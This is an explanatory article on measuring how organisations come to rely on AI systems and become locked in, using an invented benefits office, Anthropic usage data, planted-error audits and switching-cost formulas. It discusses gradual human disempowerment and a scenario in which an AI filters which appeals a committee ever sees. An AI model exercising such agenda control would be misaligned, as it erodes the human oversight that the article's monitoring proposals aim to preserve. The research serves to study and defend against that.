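# Measuring cumulative reliance on AI systems and thresholds of lock-in

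## What reliance, dependence and lock-in mean

People now delegate much of their reading, writing, programming and decision-making to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each use is usually small, such as a clerk asking for a summary or a programmer accepting a suggested line of code, and it speeds up the work. Over the years, though, skills may fade from lack of practice, departments may stop hiring people who could do the work by hand, and records and procedures may come to depend on one supplier's product. Cumulative reliance is this gradual build-up, and lock-in is the state in which leaving has become too expensive or impractical. Economists have long studied customers who cannot easily leave a supplier, and sociologists have studied how one party's need gives another party power. More recently, AI safety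 researchers have asked whether people could become locked in to AI through help they welcome each time they receive it.

An invented example helps distinguish reliance, dependence and lock-in. In a public benefits office, 100 caseworkers decide claims. Before they had AI, they decided 7,000 a month. Now an AI system reads the files and proposes decisions, and the same 100 people decide 10,000.

### Four terms that come apart

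Reliance is using an AI system's output to get something done, whether or not one could do without it. The term describes behaviour and does not imply a mistake. Overreliance is the narrower fault of accepting a wrong output or delegating a task one should have kept. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as an action rather than a feeling of trust, and distinguishes it from overdependence, a lasting pattern of letting the system replace one's own judgment and learning. The paper also notes that either can occur without the other. For example, someone who relies on a system that is always right never overrelies on it, but may still become unable to work without it.

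Dependence is the loss that would follow from withdrawing the AI, including any fall below what people could do before they had it. If the invented office lost its system and its caseworkers had kept their skills, output would drop from 10,000 cases a month to about 7,000, and the office would lose only what the AI had added. If the caseworkers had become worse at deciding claims on their own, output would drop below 7,000, leaving the office worse off than if it had never had AI.

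*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962), a standard analysis in sociology, holds that one party's dependence on another rises with how much it cares about the goals the other helps it reach. Dependence falls as those goals become available elsewhere, allowing for the money and effort the alternatives require. Emerson left the exact formula to be settled by experiment. The analysis doesn't count how often the two parties deal with each other, so dependence can differ from reliance. A manager who runs every email through a chatbot, but could write each one unaided in two more minutes, relies on it heavily and depends on it very little. A small bank that uses an AI system only twice a year relies on it lightly, but is still dependent if it has no other way to amend an old payments program that its staff can no longer read.

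*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale based on the same idea to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The scale runs from users who treat AI as one tool among many and function normally without it to users who cannot get through the day without it. Users are placed higher on the scale mainly because they have trouble when the AI is unavailable.

Provider lock-in is a state in which leaving an AI supplier costs a customer more than a better alternative would bring. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) attributes switching costs to investments that suit only the current seller and that the buyer would have to make again for a new one. According to *Co-ordination and Lock-in* (Farrell and Klemperer), customers therefore stay even when another supplier has become more efficient, which gives their current seller power over them. *When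 Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) distinguishes three levels at which an organisation using AI can become locked in: its software, its computing infrastructure, and the way it produces software, when developers fit their tests, tools and skills to a particular AI model. A firm could replace all its software and still be locked in by the way it produces software.

Technology lock-in is a state in which returning to work without any AI is no longer practicable, whichever supplier one uses. A law firm that has spent three years fitting its templates and checks to one company's model may be unable to benefit from a rival's better one, but this is only provider lock-in, because its lawyers could go back to drafting contracts themselves. A translation agency that sends each job to whichever of five models is cheapest that morning, and no longer employs anyone who can translate, is in technology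 lock-in. It can drop any one supplier the same day, but it could not operate if it dropped all five.

*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats lock-in as a strict form of path dependency, in which a past choice effectively puts the alternatives out of reach. Taken literally, that would cover very little, since an organisation can nearly always switch a machine off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a more useful test, which is whether reversing the delegation is practicable. An organisation may keep the legal authority and the physical means to stop a system and yet have no workable replacement. Fallback systems, staff who still know the work and rehearsed changeover procedures all make reversal easier, so an organisation that maintains them can use a great deal of AI and stay some way from technology lock-in.

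### Flows and stocks

Acts of help are a flow, counted per day or per month, as are the 10,000 cases that the hypothetical office decides each month. A stock is what exists at a given moment. The office's stocks include the caseworkers who can still decide a hard claim alone, the senior staff who could teach newcomers, the written procedures, and the case data in a form that another supplier could read. A server failure can stop a flow within a minute. How the office then copes depends on its stocks, which took years to build.

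A simple sum connects the two:

skill next month = skill this month − skill lost + skill renewed

Only a stock can be cumulative, because only a stock carries anything over from one month to the next. A running count of the times AI has helped never falls, but it has no effects of its own. Someone can use a calculator ten thousand times and still be able to do long division just as well. The count matters only to the extent that each use has a lasting effect, and the size of that effect and how fast it fades are empirical questions. If practice and training restore as much skill each month as disuse erodes, the stock stays level however long the help continues.

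A stock of skill can also shrink without any use of AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms put less into training for a task and individuals put less into learning it once they expect machines to take it over, even before the machines have fully arrived. If the invented office had cancelled its training course a year before it bought the AI, its stock of skill would have begun to shrink while its use of AI was still zero, so usage records would not have shown the decline.

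The investments behind provider lock-in also accumulate as a stock. Each template, test and afternoon of staff training that fits only the current system adds a little to what the office would have to replace if it changed providers.

### Why the total matters

Emerson analysed dependence in order to explain power, and he defined the power of A over B as equal to the dependence of B on A. Power in this sense is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, even if A never makes a demand. A provider that has never raised a price or changed its terms against a customer's wishes may still have gained a great deal of power over that customer. The provider also depends on the customer for fees, so its advantage is the difference between the customer's dependence and its own. A company with thousands of customers will usually need any one benefits office less than the office needs the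 company.

A helpful act can therefore make the AI, or whoever supplies it, slightly harder to do without, which slightly increases the supplier's influence. Emerson wrote about persons and groups, and his account also fits suppliers. It is harder to say whether an AI system could hold such influence in its own right, but the concern about how these small increases add up applies either way.

Moral philosophers use the doctrine of double effect to judge acts that do good but also foreseeably do some harm. They usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists four traditional conditions. The act must be good in itself or at least morally neutral, the agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a proportionately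 grave reason for allowing the bad effect. The last condition, proportionality, means that the foreseen harm must not be excessive in relation to the good.

Under the doctrine of double effect, a harm is not permissible merely because it is foreseen and not intended. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor intends only to relieve the pain. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require agents to minimize the foreseen harm and to look for less harmful ways to achieve the same end. For AI, that could mean offering help in a form that still gives people some practice.

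Some cases of growing dependence fail the conditions about intention and means before the question of proportion arises. Klemperer describes firms that sell cheaply at first to win customers whom they can charge more once leaving has become expensive. Such a firm counts on the customer's dependence to make its money, so the dependence is not a side effect.

When the aim really is to help, a single act is easy to justify. In the invented office, one proposed decision gets one claimant an answer sooner and takes away one occasion for a caseworker to practice. Catholic moralists, according to the same encyclopedia entry, weigh a bad effect by how bad it is, how far it depends on the act, how close it stands to the act, how certain it is and how strongly one is bound to prevent it. By nearly all of these criteria, the increment, the small addition that one act of help makes to total reliance,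 seems negligible. It is tiny and uncertain, and much the same total would build up without it. But the same is true of every case the office handles, and together these cases could leave the office unable to do its job unaided. Philosophers disagree on whether to weigh the act or the total when many acceptable acts might add up to an unacceptable result. Part of the answer depends on whether the harm grows evenly or jumps at a threshold, a level of reliance beyond which a small increase brings a disproportionately large or hard-to-reverse change.

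The QWERTY keyboard is a familiar example in economics of small, sensible choices with a lasting result. Each early typist had good reason to learn the keyboard that others already used, and Klemperer remarks that it is hard to see what could have persuaded them to wait for something better. It is disputed whether a much better keyboard ever existed, but either way, QWERTY became the standard through many individual choices, without anyone deciding that it should.

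### Who has raised the worry about AI

Kulveit and colleagues make the most ambitious version of the argument. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to run. As AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Where a system already rewards something bad for people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Problems in one system also spread to others, as when money buys policy. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, a loss that Kulveit and colleagues argue could be irreversible. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, through "the cumulative effect of many smaller shifts" as firms, governments and individuals follow their own incentives.

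In Emerson's terms, the argument is that people come to depend more on AI while institutions come to depend less on people. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, where a government that does not need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. Similarly, a caseworker whom the office could replace has lost some influence even if their skills are intact, so tests of skill alone would miss this loss. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of the thresholds among the open research questions.

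Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. It leaves out that people notice what is happening to them, organise and push back, so it describes a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is a good objection to the forecast, but it does less to answer the underlying question, because people can only push back against a loss they can see, and a loss that happens in very small steps is easy to miss. Sharma and colleagues likewise argue that episodes which seem innocuous one at a time can compound, but they could examine only single conversations and so did not measure this.

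*AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper by Kim, Lee and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that safety research has concentrated on making AI systems behave as people want and on regulating effects such as unemployment, and has neglected the danger of depending on the systems at all. The paper uses "AI lock-in" for a process in which excessive reliance erodes skill, reduces people's capacity to function independently and leaves them exposed when AI becomes unavailable or compromised. It says this is already emerging for individuals, societies and nations, and that service failures or geopolitical conflict could make it much worse. The term covers several problems that can occur separately. For example, an office full of skilled caseworkers may still be unable to work during an outage if all its files are on the supplier's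 servers, so anyone measuring the danger has to measure loss of skill and loss of access to files separately.

### When dependence is harmless

People depend on many technologies and mostly benefit from them. Few sailors can still navigate by the stars, but Sharma and colleagues do not think this disempowers anyone who has satellite navigation. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only when they need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values.

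Ibrahim and colleagues argue that losing skills to language models matters more than losing speed at mental arithmetic to calculators. The loss to calculators arguably matters little, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually have low stakes. Language models, they say, are not yet reliably correct across the many fields in which people use them, and the skills at risk, such as critical reasoning and judgment, support almost everything else a person does. The models have improved fast, which weakens the point about errors but not the one about foundational skills. Kulveit and colleagues add that earlier machines made people more productive or took over narrow tasks, leaving them other work that somebody needed them to do, whereas AI may come to compete with them across nearly all work.

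Dependence is not bad in itself. A hospital depends almost completely on electricity, but it keeps generators as a fallback. Dependence becomes bad when withdrawing the technology would do serious harm and no fallback exists, or when it gives a supplier influence that the people affected cannot resist or escape. It is also bad when people lose the skill they need to tell whether the technology is serving them well. Someone who uses a calculator can usually still spot an absurd answer, but a caseworker in the invented office who can no longer decide a hard claim alone has probably also lost the ability to see when the AI has decided one wrongly.

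## Measuring how much AI is used and how much is delegated to it

Usage share is a fraction, so its value for a single workplace can vary widely depending on the denominator. Suppose the 100 caseworkers in the hypothetical benefits office worked 15,000 hours and decided 10,000 cases last month. Their job involves 20 kinds of task, such as checking identity documents and explaining a refusal on the phone.

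| What the office counts | Last month in the invented office | Usage share |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96 of 100 caseworkers used AI at least once | 0.96 |
| Outputs | Caseworkers used AI in 8,000 of 10,000 cases | 0.80 |
| Kinds of task | Caseworkers used AI for 8 of 20 | 0.40 |
| Working hours | Caseworkers spent 3,750 of 15,000 hours working with AI | 0.25 |
| Tokens | The AI processed 400 million tokens | No share |

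All four shares are correct, so a manager can quote 0.96 to justify buying the system or 0.25 to reassure the staff union.

The share of people who have used AI is the easiest measure to collect, but it soon stops being useful because once nearly everyone has tried AI, it can hardly rise, even if each person uses AI much more.

Counting the tasks in which AI is used shows how far it has spread across a job. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, a 2025 paper on the chat logs of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, matched conversations to a US database that breaks occupations down into tasks. About 36% of occupations had some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4% had it in at least three quarters. The threshold for counting a task was low, at 15 conversations from five accounts. By early 2026 the share of occupations with AI use in at least a quarter of their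 tasks had risen to 49%. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this figure a cumulative estimate, so a task that people tried and later gave up presumably stays in the count. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) instead presented it as the share of jobs that can now use AI in a quarter of their tasks.

Estimates of what AI could do are even higher. According to one that Anthropic uses for comparison, language models could theoretically do 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones. These figures describe potential, so they don't measure how much people currently rely on AI.

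Hours come closer to measuring how much of the working day involves AI. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code, its programming tool, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, about half of a full-time job. But hours are harder to interpret for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, because they can work while their users do something else. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, so agent hours can't be read as a share of the working day.

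Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. There is no equivalent total for humans, so token counts can't be used to calculate AI's share. They also depend heavily on what people ask for. Anthropic found that conversations about better-paid work tend to use more tokens, but there are large exceptions. For example, pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. Token counts are more useful for comparing suppliers.

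The hypothetical office should count cases, because it would still have to decide them if the AI were gone. It should count hard cases separately, because the share of cases handled with AI is 0.80 whether the 2,000 that caseworkers handle without it are the simplest renewals or the most difficult appeals.

### What surveys, official records and provider logs cover

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) provide some of the most careful evidence on AI use at work in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, which links a survey of Danish workers to administrative records. They invited 115,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including accountants, teachers, software developers and office clerks. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed the survey in November and December 2024. Because the invitees came from a government register, the sample includes workers who had never used a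 chatbot.

Where employers did not encourage chatbot use, provide a chatbot or offer training, about 41% of workers had used one at work at least once and 7% used one daily. Where employers did all three, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily. Even in these workplaces, the usage share depends heavily on whether it counts everyone who has ever used a chatbot at work or only daily users. Measuring AI use from purchasing records could miss workers like the 41%, who started without any help from their employer.

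The official records contain each job's monthly earnings, hours and occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in these for chatbot users and non-users after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a method that removes any fixed difference between the two groups. The estimated effects on earnings and hours centred on zero and were precise enough to rule out average effects above 2%. This held even for daily users. Over the same period, employers were rewriting policies and some users were taking on new tasks. A government that tracked only earnings and hours would therefore have seen almost no change as reliance grew.

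The Danish survey covers only exposed occupations, so its shares are probably higher than those for the whole workforce. A 2025 Gallup poll found that 40% of all US employees used AI at work, twice the share in 2023. The Danish answers are also two years old, a long time in this field. Respondents can only report AI use that they notice and remember, so the survey will miss AI that works unseen inside other software.

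Provider logs record what users typed and what they got back, so they don't depend on anyone's memory, and they cover millions of conversations. But a provider's logs cover only its own product. If a caseworker switches from Claude to ChatGPT, Anthropic's data show one fewer user, just as they would if the caseworker had stopped using AI. Logs also leave out non-users, so they can't show what share of the workforce uses AI, and they rarely establish who the user is. A question about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from someone on a diet. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in what its figures show, although it publishes much of the underlying data for others to examine.

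An office measuring its own usage share has an advantage over all these researchers because it can combine its case-management logs with an anonymous survey about the chatbots staff use on their own initiative.

### Automation and augmentation in Anthropic's logs

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how much people use Claude and how they divide work with it. Claude reads a sample of conversations and assigns all but a few to one of five modes. In "directive" conversations, the user hands over a task, such as formatting a document, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In "feedback loop" conversations, the user mostly relays results, such as each new error message from a program. The Index counts both modes as automation. It counts the other three as augmentation: refining a piece of work together, asking for an explanation, and asking Claude to check the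 user's own work.

| Data from Claude's chat service | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

The rise in directive use drew attention when Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) published the August figures in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. They suggested that better models needed fewer corrections, or that users had become more confident about delegating whole tasks. Three months later, more than half of the rise had gone. In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) said that new features may have encouraged collaboration, but maintained that the underlying trend was still towards automation. Augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026. The rise within the chat service has therefore partly reversed, and the evidence for an underlying rise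 is little more than the gap between 27% and 32%.

Some of the change may come from using different versions of Claude to classify the conversations. Appel and colleagues classified the August conversations with two versions and got 45% automation from the older one and 49% from the newer. The November edition used an even newer version. The four-point fall in automation between August and November is no larger than the difference between the two August results, but the swings in directive use are too large to attribute so easily to the change of version.

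The larger problem is that work has been leaving the chat service. Businesses connect their own software to Claude through its API, an interface for programs, and automation is much more common there. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that 77% of API use was automated in August 2025, against about half in the chat service. It also found that automation was the more common pattern for 97% of the kinds of task in the API and 47% in chat. The 77% is a share of individual records, while the 97% is a share of kinds of task. In November, directive use made up 64% of API records and 32% of chats.

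Coding in particular has been moving from chat to the API. If the users who delegate most leave the chat service, those who stay will look more collaborative on average, even if nobody has changed their habits. This could explain some of the reversal but not all of it, because automation also fell sharply in the API data in February 2026. Claude Code had by then become a large part of that traffic, and it splits one job into many small requests, so the fall may reflect a change in what a single record contains. It is unclear from Anthropic's data whether people as a whole delegated more to Claude in early 2026 than a year before.

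The latest update to Anthropic's Index, in June 2026, puts more weight on autonomy, meaning how much Claude decides for itself, rated from 1 to 5. Autonomy differs from automation in that a request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated but leaves Claude few decisions, whereas building a website leaves it many. For nearly every type of output, people gave Claude more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks. The average gap was 0.37 points, and about two thirds of it came from people delegating more when doing the same tasks. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. A gap remained between sessions using the same model, so product design probably affects how much people delegate.

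More use does not always bring more delegation. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to use it in directive ways. Part of this difference is selection, since the logs no longer contain early users who were disappointed and left. Countries where people use Claude more also show less automation, after adjustment for task type.

The June edition also included the first results of a user survey, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 and linked to respondents' usage. About 9,700 respondents remained after it excluded infrequent users. The sample is unusual, with roughly 30% working in computing and mathematical occupations, against 4% of US employees, and only 12% women. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and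 job security. Of all respondents, 68% said that they learned more with AI, and heavy delegators said so about as often as everyone else. People who have stopped practising a skill may not notice that they are losing it, and Anthropic acknowledges that these self-assessments don't rule out such a loss.

Automation in the Index is also a poor measure of delegation, because the logs don't show what happens to the output after it leaves the conversation. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* warns that people may edit the answer elsewhere, so the true share of collaboration could be higher than it appears. Delegation here means work that AI completes without a person doing or independently checking it, so a directive request followed by an hour of correction doesn't count. The Index can also miss delegation, as when a caseworker goes back and forth with Claude five times over the tone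 of a refusal letter but never checks whether the claimant was entitled to the money.

### Overrides, checks and planted errors

To measure delegation, an organisation has to track AI outputs until they take effect. In the invented office, caseworkers use AI in 8,000 of 10,000 cases and independently check 3,000 of those 8,000. The other 5,000 go out without an independent check, so the delegation rate is 5,000 out of 10,000, or 0.50.

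That figure depends on what the office accepts as a check. In an independent check, a person reaches a view from the claimant's file and then compares it with the proposal. Clicking "approve" is not enough, and neither is reading the AI's reasoning and finding it plausible. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the US research organisation RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes a similar habit of writing down ideas before asking a model, for fear of accepting whatever it offers. He suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI has authority over one task or many. The time is easy to log. If a file takes ten minutes to read and a caseworker approves the proposal after forty seconds, the office should count that case as delegated.

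Checking everything takes a lot of time. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produce. If an independent check took 20 minutes in the invented office, checking the remaining 5,000 cases would take about 1,670 hours a month, the full-time work of 11 caseworkers. Some workers already do this kind of work. Humlum and Vestergaard sorted the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described and found that 35% involved quality review or ethics and compliance, though this includes teachers trying to detect homework written by AI.

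The override rate, the share of AI proposals that people reject or change, is easier to collect but ambiguous. Suppose that caseworkers in the invented office override 10 of every 1,000 proposals, and that 5 of those 10 were wrong and 5 were good. If the AI got only 5 of the 1,000 wrong, the caseworkers caught every error. If it got 50 wrong, they let 45 bad decisions through. The override rate is 1% in both cases. A falling rate can mean that the AI has improved or that people have stopped checking.

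The office can tell these apart by planting errors. It takes files on which experienced staff have already agreed the right decision, attaches a wrong proposal to each, mixes them into the normal queue and counts how many the caseworkers accept. The office must intercept these decisions before they reach a claimant. If caseworkers accept 60 of 100 planted errors, the estimated acceptance rate is 60%, with a margin of about 10 percentage points either way. The planted errors should include both obvious and subtle ones, since people who would catch a misplaced decimal point may miss an exemption that the AI has overlooked. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when, because people who expect a test read more carefully than usual.

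Acceptance of planted errors is the most informative of these measures because it shows whether human reviewers catch errors. An office that reports a delegation rate of 0.50 but accepts most planted errors has in practice delegated far more than half of its decisions.

### Decisions that a group makes

Override rates suit decisions that one person makes. For boards, committees and legislatures, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes metrics from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a set of members who can settle a matter if they agree, whatever the others want. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. The metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

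Suppose a committee of five people in the invented office decides appeals by majority vote. Any three, four or five members can decide an appeal, so there are 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 decisive coalitions, of which the 10 groups of three are minimal. Now suppose the office replaces members with AI systems that have full votes.

| AI members out of five | Minimal coalitions with only humans | Mixed minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions with only AI | Average number of humans in a minimal coalition |
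|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 1.2 |

Replacing humans with AI members changes only the composition of the decisive coalitions. There are always 16 of them, and three votes always suffice, so counting the coalitions or measuring their size would not detect the change. The average number of humans per coalition falls by 0.6 with each replacement, but the number of all-human coalitions drops from 10 to 4 with the first. When there are two AI members, the three humans can still decide alone if they all agree, but after a third replacement they cannot, and the AI members can decide without them.

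Moon and Boudreaux call the addition of AI members "AI enfranchisement" and describe two other ways people can lose influence. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. If the invented committee shrank from five people to three, two could decide instead of three, and here the size of the minimal coalition does reveal the change. In agenda control, the AI has no vote but influences which options people see. An AI might send the committee 30 of the month's 200 appeals and dismiss the rest. All five members would still be human and still vote by majority, so the table would show no loss. To capture the loss, the office would have to count the AI as a participant that must agree before an appeal can succeed. Every minimal coalition for granting an appeal would then contain the AI and three people, so no group of humans could grant one alone.

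In the model's irreversible end state, a single minimal coalition can decide everything. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a group is from this point. The condition alone is too broad, because it also fits a committee of five people who have agreed to act only unanimously, where the single minimal coalition is the whole committee. Monitoring must therefore also track who is in the coalition. It must track how members behave as well, because the metrics describe only who could decide. If the three humans on a mixed committee have followed the AI members' recommendation in each of the last 200 appeals, their power to outvote the AI members may be only formal. A committee should therefore report its override rate along with its coalitions.

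Moon and Boudreaux ask researchers to build tests of how an AI system affects human decision-making, since existing evaluations measure capabilities, safety and alignment instead. RAND reports that work on such "agency audits" is under way. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to track the composition of coalitions over time, because individual changes may not look alarming, and to assess whether they could restore human decision-making if necessary. For high-stakes areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure, they suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. In the five-member example, a rule that humans must hold at least three seats would preserve one all-human coalition, but a single human who sided with the AI members could defeat the other two.

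### Why neither number measures dependence

The invented office now has a usage share of 0.80 and a delegation rate of 0.50. Neither figure measures how much output it would lose without AI. The loss would be 30% if its caseworkers could still decide 7,000 cases a month unaided, and more if their skills had faded, but the usage share and the delegation rate would be the same either way.

Both numbers describe only what people do while using AI. For *Economic primitives*, Claude also read conversations and estimated whether users could have completed the task without AI. It judged that they could have for 96% of requests about managing everyday life and 82% of those about software development. This is the right question, but a model's guess from a transcript is weak evidence of a person's abilities, far weaker than their performance without AI. The estimates also consider one task at a time,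 and a caseworker who can decide any single claim alone may still be unable to decide a hundred in a month.

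## Measuring the cost of changing provider

Some of the invented office's dependence on AI is on one supplier, and that part is the easiest to price. The office can list the work involved in moving to a rival, get quotes and add them up. The total is its switching cost, which includes the money and time the move would take and the output the office would lose.

### What leaving would cost

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists the switching costs that help US AI companies keep their customers when Chinese competitors appear. Chat histories, and the personalisation built on them, are hard to move between providers. Firms have to configure agents such as Claude Code, give them permissions and connect them to other software. They also accumulate prompts and tests tuned to one model. A public office would also have to retrain its staff and check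 again that the system's proposals are accurate and lawful. It might have to pay two suppliers during the changeover.

Suppose the hypothetical office uses only written prompts at first. A year later, its staff have built 12 custom agents, each using the supplier's model for one job, such as chasing missing payslips.

| Part of the exit cost (invented office) | With prompts only | With 12 custom agents |
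|---|---|---|
| Moving case data and chat history | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Rewriting prompts and agents | $5,000 | $65,000 |
| Retraining 100 caseworkers | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Re-validating the system | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Paying two suppliers during the changeover | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | $150,000 |

The office is locked in to its supplier if this exit cost exceeds the value of the better alternative. Here a rival offers an equally good system for $4,000 a month less, and the office expects the saving to last 24 months, so the alternative is worth $96,000 before discounting. The office would gain $36,000 by leaving if it had only prompts, but would lose $54,000 if it had 12 agents, so in the second case it stays with the more expensive supplier.

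Each agent adds $7,500 to the exit cost: $5,000 to rebuild it and $2,500 to re-validate it. With four agents, leaving would cost $90,000 and still be worthwhile. The fifth raises the cost to $97,500 and locks the office in, though whoever approved it probably considered only whether it would save caseworkers time. The original cost of building the agents is irrelevant, because the office can't recover that money by staying.

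The exit cost also limits how much more than its rival the supplier can charge. Spread over 24 months, $150,000 is $6,250 a month, and the office would save money by leaving if the price difference were larger than that. The supplier already charges $4,000 a month more, so it could add up to $2,250. If the office had never built the agents, the limit would have been $2,500 a month.

These results depend heavily on how long the rival's advantage lasts. Discounting at 1% a month reduces the $96,000 to about $85,000, which changes neither decision. But if the advantage lasted only a year, it would be worth $48,000, and the office would be locked in even if it had only prompts to move. AI companies release better models several times a year, so the rival's lead may well be short. The office might then do better to invest in software that can send the same request to any of several models, which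 would make every later move cheaper.

The estimates for agents are probably the least reliable, because the office can't know how a new model will respond to old instructions. The office could improve them by moving one or two agents to the rival's model and timing the work.

### Estimating switching costs from prices and market shares

Regulators rarely see a customer's internal estimates of switching costs. Shy (2002), in *A quick-and-easy method for estimating switching costs*, derives these costs from prices and market shares, which outsiders can often observe.

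Suppose that suppliers A and B sell identical products at prices p_A and p_B to N_A and N_B customers, and that serving a customer costs them nothing. A customer who leaves A for B pays B's price plus the switching cost, S_A. To win A's customers, B would therefore have to charge slightly less than p_A − S_A. It would then serve everyone, but its existing customers would pay the lower price too. B has no reason to try this as long as it earns at least as much from its present customers:

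p_B × N_B ≥ (p_A − S_A) × (N_A + N_B)

In Shy's model, A charges the highest price that satisfies this condition, which makes the two sides equal. Solving for the switching cost gives:

S_A = p_A − p_B × N_B / (N_A + N_B)

If A charges $30 and has 70 customers, while B charges $20 and has 30, then S_A = 30 − 20 × 30/100 = $24. B currently earns $600. To win all 100 customers, it would have to charge $6 and would again earn $600. The estimate is much larger than the $10 difference in price because it is the switching cost at which B gains nothing by cutting its price to take the whole market.

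The method works best for products that are nearly the same whoever sells them. *Measuring Switching Costs in the Italian Residential Electricity Market* (Magnani, Manenti and Valbonesi, 2020) adapted it to households choosing an electricity company and found the highest costs among customers of the former national monopoly. The paper cautions that even in this market, the estimate includes any friction that keeps people from the cheapest offer, without separating the causes. *Switching Costs in the Finnish Retail Deposit Market* (Takalo, 2020) applied the method to bank customers and estimated costs from 200 to nearly 1,400 euros. The highest was for a bank whose loyalty bonuses customers could not take elsewhere.

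AI models differ in quality, and the formula counts a preference for the better product as a cost of leaving it. In the same example, the formula gives B's customers a negative switching cost, 20 − 30 × 70/100 = −$1. Salies (2012), in *Asymmetric switching costs can improve the predictive power of Shy's model*, explains such results by treating each estimate as a net figure that includes the difference in quality. A's better quality raises the estimate for moving from A to B and lowers it for moving from B to A. If the true switching cost is the same in both directions, it must be $11.50 and A's quality advantage must be worth $12.50, since 11.50 + 12.50 = 24 and 11.50 − 12.50 = −1. More than half of the original $24 estimate would then reflect A's better quality rather than the cost of switching.

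Even this correction may fail for AI, because customers who have built agents around A's model probably face higher switching costs than those who only chat with B's. Running a large model is also expensive. If serving each customer cost $10, B would gain less from taking A's customers, and the estimate of S_A would fall from $24 to $17.

Customers who use several providers at once pose a more serious problem for the formula. All 100 customers might have accounts with both suppliers and be able to move any task in seconds, but send 70% of their work to A because it is better at long documents and 30% to B because it is cheaper for short letters. If a regulator uses these shares of work as market shares, the formula still gives a switching cost of $24, although the true cost is close to zero. Salies also notes that laboratory experiments only weakly support Shy's account of how firms set prices.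 For AI, the formula is therefore better for illustrating how switching costs protect a supplier than for measuring them.

### Do AI customers actually switch?

Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models from different companies through one interface. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) used OpenRouter's daily usage data from January to April 2025 to study the release of three new models. Developers adopted each one quickly, and its use levelled off within weeks. Popular apps also used several models, which economists call multi-homing.

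Other findings in the same data suggest loyalty. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, but use of competing companies' models did not visibly change. Claude 3.7 remained popular even though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper ($1.25 per million input tokens, against $3) and scored higher on a programming benchmark (72.9%, against 60.4%). Fradkin could not tell whether developers stayed for qualities that benchmarks miss, for the brand, or because their tools worked better with Claude. Only the last is clearly a switching cost. The mix of models within an app is also weaker evidence of switching than it seems, because each user might always choose the same model.

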